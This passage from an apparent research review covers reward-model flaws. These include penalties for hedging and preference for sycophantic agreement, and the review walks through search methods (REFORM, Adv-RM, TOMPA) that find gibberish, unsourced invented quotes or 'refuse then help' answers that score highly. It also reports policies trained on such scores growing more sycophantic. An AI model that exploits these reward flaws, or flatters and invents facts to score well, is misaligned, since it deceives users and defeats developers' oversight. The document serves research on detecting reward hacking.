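Now imagine a better reward model that gives a correct answer 5 points if it is direct and 4 if it is hedged, and a wrong answer 0 points if it is direct and 1 if it is hedged. A probe that used only correct answers would find that both reward models prefer directness, which is desirable when the answer is correct. Averaging over correct and wrong answers would also mislead. The better model favours directness by 1 point on correct answers and hedging by 1 point on wrong ones, so its average preference is zero, the same as for a model that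 ignores wording. Researchers therefore need to report the results for correct and wrong answers separately.

The four scores also determine when a policy gains by hedging. If the policy has a probability p of being right, then speaking directly instead of hedging changes its expected reward by

p × [r(correct, direct) − r(correct, hedged)] + (1 − p) × [r(wrong, direct) − r(wrong, hedged)]

If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected gain from stating it confidently instead of hedging is 3p + 2.5(1 − p) under the first reward model. This is positive for every p, so a policy maximizing reward would never hedge, even when guessing. Under the second, the expected gain is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the policy earns more by hedging whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The second model rewards hedging in these cases even though it scores only the text and cannot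 distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. A lucky guess stated confidently earns the full 5 points, but over many questions, a policy whose confident guesses are usually wrong loses more on its errors than it gains from lucky guesses.

Fein and colleagues used this design in 2026 on the same five reward models as in their length test. They took questions with known answers from four datasets and compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the expression of uncertainty, the order they wanted was

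r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

All five reward models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, which violates the last part of the order. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. The bias that Zhou and colleagues and Leng and colleagues reported in 2024 therefore persists in much stronger reward models, and it appears with complete answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

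The order makes sense only for a reward model that can tell which answer is correct. If a model scores "four" as the right number of chambers in a frog's heart, it will reward a confident "four", and no change in how it scores hedging would fix that. Fein and colleagues therefore also separated the questions that each model ranked correctly without hedges from those it ranked incorrectly. After they removed the part of the model's internal representation that tracked hedging, each model scored direct answers higher on the questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on the others. This suggests that the reward models had some information about their own reliability, which a general bias against hedging had masked.

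The test used only one hedge, and a fairly strong one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". A reward model might also score answers with these phrases differently. Testing hedges of several strengths would show whether the penalty grows with the doubt expressed or applies to any hedge.

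### Affirming a user's misconception

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

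The reward model scored three kinds of answer: bare corrections, with only a statement that the claim seemed wrong; explained corrections, with reasons; and sycophantic answers, with persuasive arguments that the user was right. To make the sycophantic answers as convincing as possible, Sharma and colleagues told a language model to deceive people, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

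The sycophantic answer beat the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it won 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is more striking, but it is weaker evidence that the reward model favors agreement. The bare corrections were single lines such as "I don't think that's right", while the sycophantic answers were whole paragraphs. The reward model could have scored the paragraphs higher for their length, detail or lack of hedging rather than for their agreement.

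The 45% comes from comparing paragraphs with paragraphs, but the sample is small. If the eight levels were about equal in size, the hardest contained about 33 misconceptions, which gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of their misconceptions may be true. Because the misconceptions were ranked by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true, the true ones would tend to fall in the hardest group, and a reward model that scored agreement with the user higher would be correct in those cases. Each sycophantic answer was also the best of 4,096, while the corrections were not selected this way. This makes the comparison unequal, but it resembles what happens when a policy searches for high rewards.

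Sharma and colleagues next had the Claude 2 reward model choose among 4,096 answers from a policy prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always chose a truthful answer when one was available would have chosen a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time. The reward model therefore chose a sycophantic answer over an available truthful one for about half of these misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, it chose truthful answers more often when the user began the conversation by asking for factual accuracy regardless of their beliefs. This suggests that it could identify some of the corrections as better but did not reward them enough by default.

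People made similar mistakes. Five crowd workers judged each pair of answers, one sycophantic and one truthful with an explanation, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful one, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold these misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their errors. The sycophantic answers were persuasive falsehoods that would probably have misled readers even if no user had stated the belief first.

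### Separating agreement from error

To find out whether the user's opinion affects the reward model's scores, researchers have to change the opinion and keep the answers fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, recommends varying the user's position in this way, using questions with known answers, and measuring agreement and correctness separately. In the frog example, the user could ask the question neutrally or add "I think it has four". The reward model would score "It has three" and "It has four" after each prompt.

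Since scores can't be compared across prompts, we have to measure the correct answer's lead over the wrong one within each prompt and then compare the leads. If the correct answer leads by 2 points after the neutral question and trails by 1 point after the user suggests four, the wrong answer, the suggestion has cut the lead by 3 points and reversed the ranking. A third prompt, in which the user suggests three, the correct answer, would catch a reward model that favours disagreement even when the user is right.

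In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the policy's own answers instead of constructed ones. For a prompt with a false belief, they compare the average reward of answers that endorse it with the average reward of answers that don't. They prove that if the first average is higher, a small amount of optimisation makes agreement more common. Agreeing answers had the higher average on what they call a nontrivial fraction of prompts in benchmark datasets. This method tests answers that a policy would write, which Sharma and colleagues' persuasive paragraphs may not be. But the agreeing and correcting answers can also differ in length and tone, so a gap in reward does not prove that the reward model responds to agreement itself.

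Agreeing with the user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the winning answers in three preference datasets were slightly more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A probe that counted every preference for agreement as sycophancy would have overstated the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison with human votes avoids assuming that agreement is bad, but it doesn't separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong.

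Fein and colleagues still found sycophancy, among other biases, in current reward models. Removing a single direction from the model's internal representation had reduced the bias against hedging but worked poorly for sycophancy. They suggest that sycophancy depends more on context, which is plausible because the same "yes, you're right" can be a good answer for one user and a bad one for another.

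Researchers who want to know whether a reward model favours agreement have to score answers with it, because a finished chatbot's sycophancy may come from an earlier stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were on average 100.9% of their scores after preference training, so the preference stage added almost nothing on average. These models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result does not rule out reward models as a source of sycophancy.

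## Searching for bad answers that score high

In the probes described so far, researchers write pairs to test for a flaw they already suspect, such as favouring lists or penalising hedging. But few people would think to check whether a reward model gives high scores to answers with no punctuation. To find flaws that nobody suspects, researchers run programs that search for high-scoring answers, then check whether those answers are bad.

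These searches vary mainly in how far their candidates can differ from ordinary text. A narrow search may be able to try every candidate, or at least stay close to what a policy would write. A freer search finds larger errors, but in text that a policy is less likely to produce.

### Scoring every one-token answer

A program can try every possible answer only if the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emojis and pieces of computer code. This search will find any bad one-token answer that scores high. But 128,000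 tokens make about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token ones.

All ten models ranked in the top 31 on RewardBench, but the answers they scored highest differed. Of two models from the same developer, the one with 2 billion parameters gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one with 3 billion to "freedom". The smaller model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the larger one mostly to fragments of code.

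Christian and colleagues then asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. A few tokens scored high on both questions, though one would expect a good answer to the first to be a bad answer to the second. They included evasions, such as "depends" and "impossible", and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Depends" is a defensible reply to both questions, since both ask for an opinion, but it is harder to see why "sonder" would be a good answer to the second.

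They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. After they allowed for each word's emotional tone, the effect was still statistically significant in two of the ten models for the "best" question and eight for the "worst" question. They suggest that the reward models inherit this preference from the language models they were built on.

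The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. They had the reward models score more than 7,000 of the site's entries as answers to a similar question. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so, ignoring ties, they agreed on about 64% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. One model ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The website's users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher.

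Not every difference is an error by the reward model, because the users saw pictures, were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question. But some gaps are hard to explain this way. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in the losing answers of preference data, because answers that mention them are often abusive, and that the reward models learned to penalise the names themselves. This is the opposite kind of blind spot, in which the model scores an unobjectionable answer too low.

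For longer answers, a search guided by gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the score, replaced the exhaustive search. It starts from a row of x's and swaps one token at a time for another that should raise the reward. On the model with 2 billion parameters, "LOVE" alone had scored 4.56. The search found "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, the Markdown for bold text, which scored 9.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap predicts that the version with asterisks would be preferred about 99% of the time. The search found this case of format gaming even though nobody had directed it at formatting. Researchers have also used gradient searches on process reward models.

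When the prompt was to name the worst thing ever, the same model gave 7.5 points to a garbled string that ended "This famous response WINS!" Unlike the exhaustive search, the gradient search tries only a tiny fraction of the candidates, so it may have missed higher-scoring strings. Christian and colleagues also caution that it is unclear how their findings carry over to training, where a policy writes whole answers and a penalty usually keeps it close to its starting point.

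### Steering a policy with the reward model's own scores

A token-by-token search can produce longer and more natural answers if a language model proposes the tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) do this with their REFORM method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They look for answers that clearly belong to one class, preferred or not preferred, but get a score that suits the other.

To find bad answers with high scores, they first need a policy that reliably writes bad ones. They train it on a preference dataset with the labels reversed, so it learns to write the kind of answer that raters rejected. At each step, this policy proposes its five most probable next tokens. The program then picks the token v that maximises

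r(x, answer so far + v) + α log π(v | x, answer so far)

Here π is the policy's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and would bring the unfinished answer's reward to 1.0, while another has a probability of 0.1 and would bring it to 2.0. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.74 and 0.85, so the program picks the less likely token. With α = 1, they are 0.49 and −0.30, so it picks the more likely one. To find good answers with low scores, the program uses a policy trained on the correct labels and steers it towards low reward.

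Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, where a bad answer is mostly a harmful one. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated how harmful each new answer was, to check that it still belonged to its intended class. One prompt asked how to obtain someone's personal data illegally. Both answers in the dataset complied, and they scored 3.4 and 2.8. The answer that the search found also complied and scored 6.0, even though it was full of misspellings and listed Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, as security software.

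REFORM was clearly better than simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores. For bad answers with high scores, which matter more for reward hacking, it did only about as well as making random edits or asking a language model to change a named attribute. Pathmanathan and Huang explain that the five-token limit excludes many such answers. When they allowed ten or more tokens, the search found more failures, but the text became less readable.

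The search also scores unfinished answers, although reward models learn from complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this imperfect shortcut because completing the answer after every candidate token would take too long. As a result, the search can miss an answer whose high score depends on how it ends. The reward models they tested were also weak, ranking only 63% and 69% of the ordinary test pairs correctly, so failures were probably easier to find in them than in a leading model.

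### Training a policy to attack: Adv-RM

REFORM steers a finished policy, but a researcher can also train a policy to search for bad answers that score high. Adv-RM (Bukharin et al.) does this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The policy can in principle learn to write anything, so what it finds depends on the reward used for the attack, which should be high when an answer is bad but the tested reward model scores it well.

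The difficulty is that no program can measure directly whether an answer is bad. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model as a substitute. Two reward models usually agree about ordinary answers because both have learned from many like them. On unfamiliar answers, each makes its own mistakes, so a large disagreement is a sign that at least one is wrong. The attacking policy therefore tries to

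maximise R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁ is the score from the tested reward model and R₂ is the score from the second one, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the average R₁ of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The weight λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments.

Three invented answers show why the method needs both a large λ and a threshold. Suppose T(x) = 0:

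| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but the tested model overrates it | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 | Yes |
| Bad, and only the second model scores it low | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 | Yes |
| Bad, and both models score it low | −3 | −4 | 1 | 37 | No |

With equal weights, the search would choose the good answer, because the two models' scores differ most on it. With λ = 10 and no threshold, it would choose the answer that both models score low, which the tested model has scored correctly. The search finds the bad answer that the tested model scores high only when the large weight and the threshold are used together. An answer below the threshold gets a much lower reward that still rises with R₁, so the policy first learns to score above average and then to lower the second model's score.

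After training, a filter keeps only answers that exceed the threshold and whose R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM in their simulation with a gold reward model, where it met their strict criterion for success on 92.9% of the training prompts and all 128 test prompts. They then examined how much each component contributed. On the training prompts, the success rate was 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold. They don't say whether they made these changes one at a time or cumulatively, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each component. But we would expect the fall to zero from the example, since without a threshold the policy can succeed by writing answers that every reward model rejects.

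The simulation also made it possible to check whether disagreement between reward models indicates poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 among the starting policy's ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacking policy's answers. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding very bad answers, but not for telling ordinary answers apart.

### Three leading models with different flaws

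Bukharin and colleagues next attacked three reward models that were near the top of RewardBench at the time. They used their standard criterion for success, with people or an LLM judge as the reference.

| Tested reward model | Flaw that the attack found | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
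| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from only about 50 answers for each method. The margin of error for the two Nemotron models is therefore about 10 or 11 percentage points either way, so the difference between 83% and 79% could be due to chance. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%. The sample is still large enough to show that Adv-RM works much better than the alternatives. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the tested model's scores for three times the usual number of steps, people confirmed only 18% to 24% of its attacks.

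The second row of the table shows that relying on an LLM judge alone can make a reward model look far more robust than it is. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The judge and the reward model come from the same family of language models and may share a weakness. The rule that a judge must prefer the same answer in both orders may also have lowered the figure. If Llama 405B's verdicts on these long answers often depended on the order, the attacks would count as failures even though the judge had not consistently preferred the gibberish. The published percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

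Attacks found on one model seldom worked on another. Bukharin and colleagues report weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This fits the large differences that Christian and colleagues found between reward models, and it suggests that a developer could catch many such answers by checking them with a second model. But the search exaggerates the pattern. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model served as R₂ in the attacks on the other two, so training pushed the policy towards answers that this model scored low, which were very unlikely to work on it.

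Training one attacking policy took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, about as much computation as one ordinary reinforcement learning run in their setup. A large developer can afford this, but it takes much more computation than scoring a fixed set of probes.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's policy begins by writing ordinary language, and most of what it finds is still readable. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOMPA, a method that isn't limited to readable text. A language model writes an answer, and a fixed rule replaces its tokens with unrelated ones, turning the text into gibberish. The tested reward model scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning uses the score to update the language model. Over many rounds, the language model learns to write tokens that the rule turns into high-scoring gibberish.

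The attack uses only the reward model's scores, not its internal workings. It needs no second reward model, because gibberish is a bad answer to almost any prompt. It also omits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Zhang, Huo and colleagues tried two replacement rules. One reads one model's token IDs as if they belonged to another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffles the vocabulary at random.

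The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first in the RewardBench 2 evaluation. The experiment used 100 prompts, with eight pieces of gibberish per prompt, and compared the rewards for the gibberish with those for GPT-5's answers. A later experiment repeated the test on a related model built on Qwen3-8B.

| Text | Average reward from the Llama-based model | Average reward from the Qwen-based model |
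|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | +8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from the exchanged vocabularies | +33.6 | +16.9 |
| Gibberish from the shuffled vocabulary | +43.8 | +14.8 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, the Llama-based model scored all 800 pieces of gibberish above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, by an average of 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, taken literally, that gap means odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. In the other three combinations of model and rule, the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer between 93% and 98% of the time.

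The random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and so did the shuffled text before any training, which averaged −18.2 on the Llama-based model. This is evidence that these reward models don't simply give arbitrary scores to any text unlike their training data. Most gibberish gets a low score, and only the search found the rare kinds that don't. Those are still out of distribution, but an ordinary test of unfamiliar text would not have revealed them.

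Zhang, Huo and colleagues also cut the gibberish short to see which part earned the reward. On the Llama-based model, with the exchanged vocabularies, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about +7. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the score above +30. This may be because the attacking policy was rewarded only for complete answers, so its training did not favor earlier parts that scored well on their own. A search like REFORM, which chooses each token by the score of the unfinished answer, would probably have dropped such a text well before the end.

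TOMPA's freedom also limits what it can reveal. Its replacement rules prevent it from writing a readable answer, so it cannot find a preference for flattery or for a false claim about history. It also favors whatever raises the score most, so it is unlikely to reveal a modest preference for bold text when gibberish scores 26 points higher than a good answer.

### Would a policy ever write such text?

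The obvious objection is that no normal policy would produce these answers, because developers start from a fluent model and usually penalise the policy for moving away from it. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly argue that the reward will not lead the policy to odd text if the starting policy does not write it. Best-of-n offers even stronger protection, because the reward model can only select from answers the policy has already written.

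A rough calculation shows how much the penalty protects against TOMPA's gibberish. For a single answer, the penalised reward is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that π₀ gives each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 100,000, and that π has learned to write the gibberish almost every time. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 2,048 × 11.5, or roughly 23,600. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 236 points, far more than the 26 points that the gibberish gains over a good answer. With β = 0.001, it is about 24 points, and the gibberish would just pay. In practice, the policy would also have to come across the gibberish in the first place, which is extremely unlikely if it starts from fluent text.

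The objection is weaker for Adv-RM. A policy can stop using punctuation or repeat the prompt without writing 2,000 improbable tokens in a row. Once a language model has begun to copy a prompt, each next word is easy to predict, so the penalty for the whole answer is small. But Bukharin and colleagues' comparison suggests that ordinary training seldom leads to such extremes. The policy they trained for three times the usual number of steps mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. It met their strict criterion for a successful attack on only 1.3% of test prompts.

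Under ordinary optimisation, without any adversarial training, a fluent policy can write a wrong answer that looks plausible and scores high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a mathematics question that a reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it scored. The answer was long and set out many steps, but it ignored the required format. This single case was chosen to illustrate a method for preventing such errors in best-of-n, so it doesn't show how common they are. The percentile also seems to compare answers to different questions, whose scores are not strictly comparable.

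*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores, and to 53.8% with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty reduced the increase but did not prevent it, probably because the starting policy already agreed with the user quite often.

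Realism also depends on who writes the text. If a developer uses a reward model to rank internet posts or to select training data from outside sources, no penalty restricts the writers, and someone who wanted a high rank could run their own search for text that scores high. Pathmanathan and Huang mention content ranking as a reason to want a reward model that handles altered text well.

It seems right to treat the gibberish as evidence about the reward model, not as a forecast of what a policy will write. It shows that a reward model can rank first on a benchmark and still give high scores to worthless text. The flattering answers and long wrong solutions are more useful for predicting what will go wrong in training, because a policy can reach them in small steps from its usual writing.

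### Fluent errors that the searches avoid

Beigi and colleagues train a policy, the Hacker, to raise its reward while a penalty keeps its text plausible. A second network, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal representation of each answer to estimate whether the answer is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor rates its answer as suspicious, so it has to find exploits that resemble good answers.

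The weak point is how Beigi and colleagues choose the examples of exploits that the Auditor learns from. They select an answer from the Hacker if it meets two conditions. It must score higher than the dataset's preferred answer, and the direction from the rejected answer's internal representation to its own must be unlike the direction from the rejected answer's to the preferred answer's. This rule may often pick out exploits, but an unusual and excellent answer could also meet both conditions.

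Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM is ineffective against exploits that two reward models share because of similar training data. The formula supports this claim. Suppose a fluent but false answer about medicine gets 2 points from each model. With λ = 10, its value to the attacking policy is 2 − 20 = −18, so training steers the policy away from it. Confidently wrong answers are likely to be among the shared errors that Adv-RM avoids in this way, since two reward models trained on similar text may both give high scores to the same popular misconception. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models wrongly score high.

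A second reward model built on a different language model and trained on different preference data would probably share fewer errors with the first, although widespread misconceptions could still affect both. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulation, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data, which makes shared errors especially likely. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model rank tokens similarly, even after allowing for their ranks on RewardBench.

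None of these searches checks whether an answer is true. REFORM relies on a policy trained to write rejected answers, Adv-RM on a second reward model's low score, and TOMPA on the fact that gibberish is useless. A search for confidently wrong answers could use questions with known answers. The attacking policy would receive the tested model's score only when its answer was wrong, with a penalty to keep the text fluent. Sharma and colleagues used a simpler method, sampling 4,096 defences of each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Reinforcement learning could search further, but only on subjects where the truth is already established.

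A search that finds no high-scoring bad answers is only weak evidence that a reward model is sound. Policies trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat one trick that works, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that their attacking answers were not very diverse. The Skywork model may have had other flaws that the policy never explored because repeating the prompt already scored high. Running the search from several starting policies, or penalising answers that resemble earlier finds, might reveal more flaws.

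A successful search finds failures but doesn't explain them, as Pathmanathan and Huang point out about REFORM. The misspelled answer about stealing data might have scored well because of its misspellings, its list of product names or its confident opening. To find out, a researcher has to guess which attribute mattered and test that guess with counterfactual pairs.

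## Finding and naming biases automatically

A developer with a thousand bad answers that score high still doesn't know what to fix, because the answers may share one fault or have fifty different ones. A specific description of the bias, such as "the reward model favours answers that quote an official without a source", lets the developer count how often such quotations win in the training pairs, measure the effect with counterfactual pairs, and test the next reward model for the same fault. Methods for editing a reward model without retraining it also usually require the developer to specify the bias in advance (*BiasReducer*, 2026).

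A description can also be wrong or too narrow, so an automatic method has to test the descriptions it proposes. Wang and colleagues developed a search that does this for any reward model whose scores are available, without access to its internals.

### Proposing and refining descriptions

The search runs separately for each of the 20 topics. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the topic's prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the differences.

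Wang and colleagues reversed the scores in this step, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared worst. They asked a language model which features were more common among the low-scoring answers, hoping to get features that people would dislike. They didn't mention reward models because, if told the purpose, the model might just list biases described in its training data. The program then grouped similar proposals and kept 64 descriptions.

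Next, a language model rewrites answers to add each feature, which gives the bias strength R(A) and the judge's win rate J(A) defined earlier. A good candidate has a high R(A) and a low J(A). Combining the two into one number would mean deciding how many reward points a lower win rate is worth, so the program looks for the Pareto frontier instead. A description is on the frontier if no other description has both a higher reward and a lower win rate. Suppose three candidates have these values:

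| Candidate | R(A) | J(A) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2.0 | 40% | Yes |
| Second | +1.0 | 10% | Yes |
| Third | +0.5 | 30% | No, because the second is better on both |

The program first drops some of the weakest descriptions on each measure. It then takes those on the frontier, then those in the next layer, until it has 16. A language model writes four variations of each, and the program tests the variations alongside their parents. After five rounds and 320 descriptions tested, ten remain.

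These ten went through a validation step with new prompts and three rewriters instead of one, which left up to about five descriptions per topic. The researchers then removed duplicates and anything people would not find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 topics for the final test.

### Results on Skywork-V2-8B

Before the search, Wang and colleagues checked their measurements on the formatting biases described earlier. The preference for bold text roughly matched what Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had found in an older reward model.

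Of the 17 candidates, 10 passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. The table gives the range of results across the three rewriters.

| Topic of the prompts | What the edit adds | Change in reward | How often the judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official or agency, without a source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of technical terms in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26% to 39% |
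| The model's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Political opinions | An opening claim to be objective and unbiased | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36% to 41% |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9% to 36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
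| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11% to 55% |
| Unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12% to 33% |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21% to 57% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. When a user asked how to sneak into a sold-out concert, the original answer was a one-line refusal. The edited answer kept the refusal but added that nervous behaviour and mismatched identification tend to get people caught. A policy trained on these scores could learn to refuse and then help anyway.

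Two of the ten confirmed biases are less secure than the others. An effect must appear with at least two of the three rewriters, but this rule applies to the reward model and the judge separately, so the two rewriters can differ. For encouragement to gather evidence, the reward rose with edits by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the low win rates with the judge came from edits by GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-5-mini's edits had both a higher reward and a low win rate. The same is true of the second bias, the mistakes that get people caught.

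GPT-5-mini was also the only rewriter during the search, so the search may have favoured descriptions that worked because of how that model rewrites. One rejected candidate, the use of long bullet points for TikTok ideas, raised the reward by 6.37 points with GPT-5-mini but by less than 1 point with each of the other two rewriters. Two more of the seven rejected candidates showed a similar pattern. Using all three rewriters from the start would cost more but should produce fewer candidates that depend on one rewriter.

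Some of the confirmed effects may have a simpler cause. Many of the original answers that Wang and colleagues print are very short refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding the advice about mental health more than triples that answer's length, so the reward model may be responding to any extra, polite sentence rather than to this particular advice. A third version with a neutral sentence of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

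The definition of a bias also excludes some phrases that a policy could exploit. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter. The judge showed no preference, with a win rate of 50%, so the phrase did not count as a bias. One such ending does little harm, but a policy could gain the 0.9 points on every answer without improving any of them.

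### How a typo led to triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces is the strangest of the ten. It began with a single typo in one of the sampled answers, which led the language model to propose spelling mistakes as a feature. Wang and colleagues traced the later variations:

| Step | Description | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
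| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two descriptions lowered the reward, so a search based only on reward would probably have dropped them. They presumably survived because the judge rated them so poorly, which kept them near the frontier. Switching from repeated words to extra spacing turned the loss in reward into a gain. These figures each come from at most 32 prompts, so the differences between steps are uncertain, but the final test confirmed the preference for triple spaces with all three rewriters.

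Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 pairs for each. The reward clearly rose on 11 topics and clearly fell on 7. It rose most for conspiracy theories (+2.37) and questions about the model's consciousness (+2.31), and fell most for workplace emails (−3.68). The average over the 20 topics is only about +0.07, so a test on an equal mixture of these prompts would have found almost no effect, even though triple spaces raise the reward by more than 2 points on some topics.

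No one has explained why the reward model behaves this way. A policy is unlikely to learn to use triple spaces, since none of the sampled answers the researchers checked contained them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, but they think it is hard to predict which ones will emerge in training.

### Invented details about events that never happened

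The unsourced quotation in the first row of the results is closer to the confidently wrong answers a policy might write. In one example, a user asks whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* secretly let players on different systems play together. The original answer says it can't verify this. The edited answer adds an invented statement attributed to the game's developer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was a special case of a broader bias. Before seeing the final test results, they wrote a new description by hand that asked for specific invented details and subtly false information about the event. These edits raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, about twice as much as the quotation did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size implies that the edited answer would be preferred about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

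They speculate that rewards like this may partly explain why the policies that Wen and colleagues trained became more convincing. The result also fits the penalty on hedging, because the honest answer to such a question is often that the assistant can't confirm the event. The reward model seems to score answers with more to say higher, even when the content is false. But the test doesn't compare a false answer with an equally detailed true one, so it can't show how well the reward model detects falsehood in general.

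Automatic descriptions can also be too narrow. In this case, the search found a real bias, but its description covered only one form of it. A developer who took the description literally might remove unsourced quotations from the training data and leave other invented details untouched. Someone therefore still has to read the edited answers and consider whether a broader description would fit.

### What the search can miss

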